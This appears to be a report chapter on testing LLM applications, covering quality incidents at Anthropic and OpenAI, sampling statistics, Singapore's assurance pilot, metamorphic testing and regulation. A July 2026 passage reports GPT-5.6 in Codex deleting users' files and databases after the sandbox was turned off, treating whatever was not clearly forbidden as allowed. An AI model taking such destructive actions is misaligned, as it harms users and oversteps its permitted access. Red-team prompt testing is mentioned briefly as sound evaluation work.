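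At first the routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so it would barely change an average score. If it lowered the success rate on those requests by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 points. With the same within-item variance as the airline's suite, a tester would need about 245,000 questions, each run once before the fault began and once after, for an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

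On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The share of requests affected also understates the share of users affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a long series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. On Google's cloud platform, which also sells access to Claude, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so an auditor testing Sonnet 4 there would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

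Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. It has since added a test for unexpected characters, built evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and committed to running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. Anthropic never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, so it is unknown how much that fault contributed to complaints about the model. It removed the suspect code there as a precaution.

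### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code users complained again in March and April 2026, and this time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three product changes and reports that the API was unaffected. Anyone who benchmarked the same models through the API during those weeks would have missed the decline.

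Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Its tests had correctly shown this loss of quality, but it had underestimated how much users would mind.

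The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that later calls include the reasons for previous edits. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the altered history no longer matched the copy in temporary storage and the servers had to process it again.

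This bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after an hour's pause, so a shorter test couldn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April.

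The third change added two sentences to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and the instruction went live with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

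The 3% drop is hard to assess because Anthropic did not publish the size of the evaluation or its error bars, and anyone who tests many prompt lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like evidence of a general decline. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release any changes that might reduce quality.

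InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) also covers an outside user's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which partly matches Anthropic's account.

### Complaints without one main cause

An investigation can also fail to find a single fault large enough to explain the complaints. After OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, more and more users said its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. The team had seen no sign of this in its own use or main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week that a group of engineers spent only proposing and testing explanations.

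OpenAI first changed the feedback command so that it could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. It also moved all its staff to the public set-up. Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI retired. A bug in the sampling software had made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Two extra newline characters in the model's input were harmless, and evaluations showed no problems with web search or two months of prompt changes.

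Codex can shorten a long conversation by summarising it and continuing from the summary, which is called compaction. Evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. A product can therefore get worse for its users because they start to use it differently, even if its score on the same test stays the same. The team improved the summaries and added a warning about long conversations, but it found no large problem that would explain a steady decline.

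*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a verbal habit that was concentrated in one product setting. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users said that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI staff checked its verbal habits and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT. The increase seemed harmless until it grew again with GPT-5.4. Staff then broke the count down by product setting. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other responses.

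The personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language, only partly explained the habit. The reward signal used to train the personality had favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. During training, the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, so a feature that few people used altered the model for everyone. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and mentioned the creatures even more often, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to avoid them.

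### What live data add

An A/B test is the best of the live methods for finding out whether a new version caused a change. Software assigns each customer to the old or the new version at random, so the two groups differ only in the version and by chance. The price is a large sample. When the airline compared two prompts on the same test questions, 483 questions gave it an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 84%. Live customers all ask different questions, so the airline can't subtract the difficulty of each one. If the two versions have success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of customers needed for each version is

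$$n = \frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

This gives about 1,440 customers per version, or 2,880 in all. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% would take about 25,600 per version.

Those figures also depend on the airline knowing which answers were right. It may know only who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and who wrote again. The Lisbon customer who wrongly gives up on €214 ends the conversation quickly, which might look like a success. An A/B test can also miss a fault that affects both groups, such as a routing error on servers that the two versions share.

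Grading a random sample of real conversations could reveal the Lisbon mistake if the grader sees the final text and the policy. It also tests the questions that customers actually ask. It works less well for rare faults. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a serious fault, and an LLM judge catches every one but also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, it would flag 50 real faults and about 1,000 false ones in 100,000 conversations. People checking the flags would find a real fault in about one of every 21.

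Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and users noticed the problem first in several of these cases. But complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is. Anthropic twice found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and people rarely complain about errors they can't see or compliments they enjoy.

Automatic alerts can monitor all traffic with few resources by counting things like refusals, slow replies or unexpected characters, but they detect only the signs that someone has chosen to count. An alert for Thai characters in English answers would have been easy to build in July 2025, but developers had little reason to think of it.

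### A fault in one conversation out of 2,000

If a fault occurs independently in one conversation out of 2,000, the chance that it doesn't appear in 500 tests is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.78$$

If a fault occurs in one of every 2,000 conversations, an airline that runs 500 tests has a 78% chance of missing it. The airline would need about 5,990 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. But if its assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, about 50 customers will encounter the fault in the first month. A clean result on 500 tests is consistent, at the 95% level, with any failure rate up to about 0.6%, or one conversation in 167.

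The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Rerunning 200 short questions, however many times, won't reveal a fault that occurs only after an hour's pause. But a tester who knows the conditions can find a rare fault quickly. Suppose the fault occurs only in one set-up, which accounts for 1% of conversations, and affects 5% of those. The overall rate is still one in 2,000, but 59 tests in that set-up would give a 95% chance of seeing it.

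In July 2026, Codex users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Slashdot reports that one lost almost everything on a Mac and another lost a company's live database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions were most common when users had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off both the sandbox, which confines it to certain files, and the automatic review of its actions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He explained that the model would try to change $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, but would delete the personal folder by mistake.

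Sottiaux based this explanation on a handful of reports and gave no failure rate, but it gives testers a specific case to try on a computer with nothing valuable on it. According to the Ukrainian news report *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI had warned in its safety document two weeks before the launch that the model could be careless with destructive actions and tended to assume that anything not clearly forbidden was allowed. OpenAI had found this general tendency in testing, but users with the protections switched off were still exposed to it.

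## How organisations test their own applications

A company that builds on another firm's model can test its own product to find faults before customers do. Singapore has run a public programme to learn how companies do this, and has written a guide based on what it learned.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations that had deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules excluded prototypes and required an outside firm to test the application, not just the model inside it.

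According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 15 of the 17 deployers worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers. Nine worried about breaches of industry rules, and nine about unsafe content. Thirteen had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, and most testers used only a few hundred cases. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence of how firms test but not of how well the applications worked.

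An application at Changi General Hospital summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe ran about 100 anonymised reports through it. SoftServe compared the final recommendation and eight extracted facts, such as the number of polyps, with answers prepared by the hospital and its medical experts. It also translated the medical guidelines into ordinary code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

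Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, probably because several findings can each lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendation alone would have passed those cases, yet the same mistake could change the advice for another patient. The hospital slightly changed the application's prompt to get the facts in a form that code could read, so SoftServe did not test the original version.

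The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested AskMax, Changi Airport's public chatbot. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful content. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary travellers per topic and used automatic judges to look for invented facts, toxic language and refusals to answer questions that the airport's documents covered. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before their decisions matched the criteria discussed with the airport. PRISM Eval reported how many steps it took to get a harmful answer, but no accepted pass mark exists for public chatbots, so the airport had to judge the figure against its own expectations.

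The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes how PwC tested a tool that drafts emails for staff at the bank Standard Chartered to send to wealthy clients. PwC turned the tool's system prompt into a checklist, with items such as avoiding words that promise a return. An LLM judge checked each draft against the list, and human experts graded some of the same drafts. Testing against this checklist shows whether the tool follows its instructions, but it can't reveal a bad instruction, such as the one behind the airline's euro filter.

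### The Starter Kit

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. Version 1.0, published in January, is voluntary and covers five risks.

| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions within its subject, and questions outside it that it should decline | Retrieval |
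| Bias in decisions | Compare outcomes between groups, or change one personal detail and compare | Model, system prompt, input filter |
| Undesirable content | What kinds appear, how easily, and whether the application refuses too much | Filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | What kinds of data leak, how easily, and whether the application refuses too much | Filters, system prompt |
| Adversarial prompts | Attacks typed by the user, and attacks hidden in material the application reads | Filters, system prompt |

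IMDA recommends starting with an end-to-end test, which sends realistic inputs through the whole application and grades the outputs. If the results are poor, component tests can find the cause. They are also worth running when the results look good, because an answer can be correct even when the search behind it was faulty. The guide describes two kinds of component test. One runs a component by itself, and the other switches it off to see how the results change, as in the harness experiments.

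When the tester has a correct answer for each question, the test can measure accuracy. Otherwise it can measure grounding (also called faithfulness), meaning whether the source documents support each claim. According to the pilot's report, some tools count a claim as faithful only if the source supports it, while others require only that the source not contradict it. If the assistant promises a refund within three days and the airline's policy gives no time limit, the promise is faithful only by the second definition. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the policy document is out of date.

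IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common problems, but an assistant that gets 2% of questions about travelling with infants wrong still has a 36% chance of answering 50 of them without an error.

The guide underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare faults. It repeats a claim from a guest article in the pilot's report that about 10,000 prompts per type of risk would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure, and raising the chance to 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

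IMDA tells companies to set their pass marks before testing, so that nobody moves them after seeing the results. Some failures, such as illegal content, should block a release even if they happen only once. For the rest, a company can compare the application with human staff, a similar product or its previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single piece of harmful specialist advice requires investigation whatever the overall score.

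### The test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant

An assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website answers travel questions from the airline's own documents. It finds passages by both keywords and meaning, and a model writes the answer. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test the firm ran with the airline and IMDA.

The airline's staff had already written questions and paired them with correct answers and supporting documents. Resaro added synthetic questions produced by a language model, and altered the staff's questions by introducing misspellings and synonyms. The final set had 2,800 questions, about two thirds of them fully synthetic and the rest altered versions of the staff's.

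An LLM split each reply and each correct answer into separate claims, and a judge model compared the two lists. This gave three scores for the final output:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the reply that the correct answer supports}}{\text{claims in the reply}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims in the correct answer that the reply contains}}{\text{claims in the correct answer}}$$

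$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Resaro then used three more measures to locate faults inside the application. Faithfulness is the share of the reply's claims that the retrieved documents support. Retrieval precision falls when the search returns irrelevant documents, and retrieval recall falls when it misses necessary ones.

The same scores would help explain what went wrong with the Lisbon question. Suppose the correct answer has four claims: Saver tickets are normally non-refundable, a cancellation by the airline is an exception, the customer gets €214, and the money goes back to the card used. After the filter, the reply contains only the first claim. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 25% and its F1 score is 0.4. Faithfulness and retrieval recall are both 100%, so the search worked and the model invented nothing. Either the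 model left the other three claims out of its draft or a later step removed them, and the saved draft would show which.

Resaro published its method but not the airline's scores. It mentions a recall of 0.95 only to explain what such a number would mean. Outsiders therefore can't tell how accurate the assistant was, or how much misspellings affected it.

Resaro also suggests running each question several times in future tests. It would give important claims more weight too, because plain recall counts a missing visa requirement the same as a missing detail about the lounge. In a medical example from the pilot's report, a wrong polyp count could make an otherwise complete summary useless.

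### Regression tests and simulated users

A regression test repeats a saved set of cases after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. In ordinary software, one new failure is usually enough to start an investigation. But about 16 of the airline assistant's 200 questions get a different verdict when the test is repeated, even if nothing has changed, so the airline should first repeat any item that newly fails. If an item passed five times out of five before the change and fails five times out of five now, random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

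A language model can play the customer in test conversations, as in the safety experiments. The airline might give this simulated customer a cancelled flight, a Saver ticket and an instruction to mention the cancellation only in the third message. The test would show whether the assistant then corrects its earlier answer.

Simulated users add variation of their own, as in the audit by Steel and colleagues. They may also be more patient or write more clearly than real people. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends comparing synthetic test data with real user logs and having experts check it. (Singapore AISI is the country's AI safety institute.)

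### Metamorphic tests

The airline will often lack a correct answer to compare with, especially for unusual questions. A metamorphic test avoids this problem by making a controlled change to the input and checking whether the output changes as it should. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two inputs and *f* is the application, the test has the form

$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1,x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}\bigl(f(x_1),f(x_2)\bigr)$$

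For example, two messages that differ only in the customer's name should get the same refund offer, while messages that differ in the ticket price should get different amounts. IMDA's test for bias works the same way, in that the tester changes one personal detail and compares the decisions.

A relation that requires two replies to differ can catch faults that a relation requiring them to match would miss. The euro filter deletes the refund sentence whatever the customer's name is, so a test that changes the name would pass. But if the airline changes the ticket price from €214 to €314, the replies should differ, and the filter makes them identical by deleting the refund sentence from both. The test fails, so the airline finds the fault without writing down a correct answer.

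In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 such relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three older models. In one test, GPT-4 had to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly answered "neutral", but when the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that the sentence did follow.

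Across about 560,000 tests, an average of 18% violated the relation being tested. The researchers read 937 of the violations and judged only about 60% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that some changes accidentally altered the meaning, and that in other cases both answers were acceptable. A person therefore needs to read a sample of violations before anyone reports a failure rate.

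Those experiments tested models, but in *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) applied the same idea to applications that retrieve documents, which change over time. They made more than 28,000 altered versions of test cases from five datasets. The application was expected to keep its answer when they reformatted an irrelevant document, update it when they changed a fact, and express uncertainty when they removed the evidence.

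Between 4.9% and 10.2% of the altered versions violated the expected relation, depending on the dataset. These rates apply only to deliberately altered versions, so they don't measure how often ordinary questions would get wrong answers.

The researchers made some changes to the source documents before the software split and indexed them, and others to the text that the search had retrieved. Of all the faults found, only 12% to 45% were found by both approaches. An airline that edited only the retrieved passages would miss many faults in indexing and search. Changing the documents takes longer because the software has to rebuild the index.

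Kim and colleagues also compared the alarms with correct answers. Their method's F1 score ranged from 0.927 to 1.000, while the best measure from RAGAS, a popular toolkit for testing retrieval, scored 0.570. RAGAS measures grade one answer at a time, so they don't compare answers with each other as the metamorphic test does. The result is a good reason to add metamorphic tests, but it does little to justify dropping other measures, which can find mistakes that are repeated in every answer.

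Finding a fault didn't always lead to a repair. The researchers tried retrieving more text, using a stronger model and having a model reorder the search results. For 43.1% of the faults they examined, at least one of these changes worked. The share was between 47.3% and 63.0% on four financial datasets, but only 10.2% on the fifth dataset, RepLiQA.

Before blaming a changed name for a different reply, the airline should also rerun the original message, since the reply may vary anyway.

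### A procedure for the airline

The airline should begin by reading conversations, perhaps 300 chosen at random and another 100 that led to complaints. If the assistant hasn't launched yet, the airline can read emails and call transcripts instead. Staff who handle refunds describe each failure in plain words, such as "refused a refund we owed" or "quoted a rule that doesn't exist", and group similar ones. They then decide which failures are unacceptable even once, such as showing a customer someone else's booking.

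Next, the airline builds the test suite from these conversations, after removing names and booking numbers. For each test, it records the facts a good reply must contain and, where the assistant takes an action, what the booking database should show afterwards. The test version of the assistant needs the same model snapshot, system prompt, documents and filters as the public one, but with invented bookings so that a test can't refund a real ticket. The airline should save the retrieved passages, the draft and the final text from every run.

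| Part of the suite | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Typical questions | 200 items, five runs each | Compare the new version with the old one |
| Cases that must never fail | 60 items, five runs each | Block a release after any failure |
| Metamorphic pairs | 50 pairs | Find faults where no correct answer exists |
| Hidden questions | 100 items | Check that developers haven't fitted the product to the visible ones |

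Code checks refund amounts and database entries, and an LLM judge grades completeness and tone. To validate the judge, two staff members grade the same replies separately and discuss their disagreements, which often reveal that the marking scheme is vague. The airline then adjusts the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts are close to those of the staff. It should measure the judge's error rates on newly labelled replies, because the judge will look more accurate than it is on the replies used to adjust it.

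A small pilot comes before the full test. Running 40 items twice would expose wrong answer keys, missing permissions and questions that nobody can answer from the documents. It would also give a first estimate of the variation between runs, which the airline can put into the earlier formulas to choose the number of items and runs.

The airline should write down the release rule before anyone sees the results. For the 60 critical cases, the rule is no failures in 300 runs. A version with an average failure probability of 1% across those runs would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The rule doesn't cover dangerous cases that the airline hasn't thought of.

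For typical questions, the airline might require the 95% interval for the change in pass rate to exclude a fall of more than three points. With a standard error of 1.3 points, as in the earlier comparison of two prompts, a version exactly as good as the old one would meet this rule only 64% of the time. Allowing a fall of five points would raise this figure to 97% but also let more real declines through. The airline can keep the three-point limit if it adds questions to reduce the standard error.

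After launch, the airline reruns the suite whenever it changes the model, system prompt, search index, tools or filters, even if the change is as small as the prompt edits that Commey tested. Scheduled runs when the airline has changed nothing can catch updates by the provider, and live monitoring covers questions that the suite lacks. The airline adds each confirmed fault to the suite as a new test. The Lisbon question should stay in the suite permanently, along with versions for other fares and currencies.

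### The cost of testing each product

Practitioners argue that organisations should test their own applications because general benchmarks don't measure how well a particular product does its job. A model's score on academic subjects is a poor guide to whether an airline's assistant will apply the airline's rules. In the pilot, testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check outward-facing applications for unsafe content. The pilot doesn't show that tests written for a single product find more important faults than standard benchmarks do, because it didn't compare the two and its results were not published. The comparisons of chatbots with APIs are stronger evidence for testing the product itself.

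One objection to this testing is the amount of work it takes. Many pilot projects needed 50 to 100 hours. The hospital's took about 30 hours and the bank's about 620, including 520 by PwC's staff. Running the models cost little by comparison, at a few hundred dollars for the bank. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), the testers of an assistant for money-laundering investigators spent about 120 hours and the developer about 30. The testers needed custom code to extract facts from the assistant's replies because the format kept changing, and they had to create all the test cases because they had no real client data.

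A small firm may be unable to afford that, but it can start with 50 questions about its most expensive mistakes and use ordinary code to grade as many of the answers as possible. Much of the effort goes into deciding what counts as a good answer, and the firm can reuse that work each time it tests.

Another objection is that results can't be compared when each organisation uses its own test. An airline's assistant that passes 85% of one test may be better than another airline's that passes 90% of a different one. Singapore AISI accepts that results are hard to compare across deployments and calls for shared reporting standards. A customer choosing between products could ask both the same questions. The objection matters less for a firm deciding whether to release an update, because the firm needs to compare the update with its own current version.

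Overfitting is harder to avoid because developers who see the test questions can keep editing the product until it passes them, without making it better at others. SoftServe suspected that the hospital's prompt might have had this problem but did not investigate further.

A test score can be too high even without deliberate tuning. Suppose the airline tries 20 equally good prompts, runs each once on its 200 questions and keeps the highest scorer. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.4 points, the winner's score will be about 2.6 points too high on average. Running the winning prompt again and using the new score would remove this error. To find out whether the prompt suits only those 200 questions, the airline needs to test it on the hidden questions, and it has to replace them once developers have used them to make decisions.

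### How the law separates models from systems

The Starter Kit is voluntary, but some laws require evidence about a model, a product or both. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for AI systems, which include products built on those models. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Their evidence should identify the model snapshot and describe the software used to test it, since even an API adds filters and instructions.

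For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires suitable accuracy and robustness, and tests against measures and thresholds set in advance. A model's benchmark score can't show that a screening system meets these requirements, because the employer's instructions and data also affect who gets an interview. One of the pilot's projects tested a finished recruitment tool by comparing its selection rates by sex and race.

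A refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the airline would still have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. The evidence that it has done so is what the website displays.

A proposed Canadian law names the types of harmful content that Steel and colleagues tested for in their audit. To show how often its chatbot exposes users to such content, a company would need to test the public app with its usual model, filters and account settings. API results could be badly misleading, as they would have been for ChatGPT in that audit.
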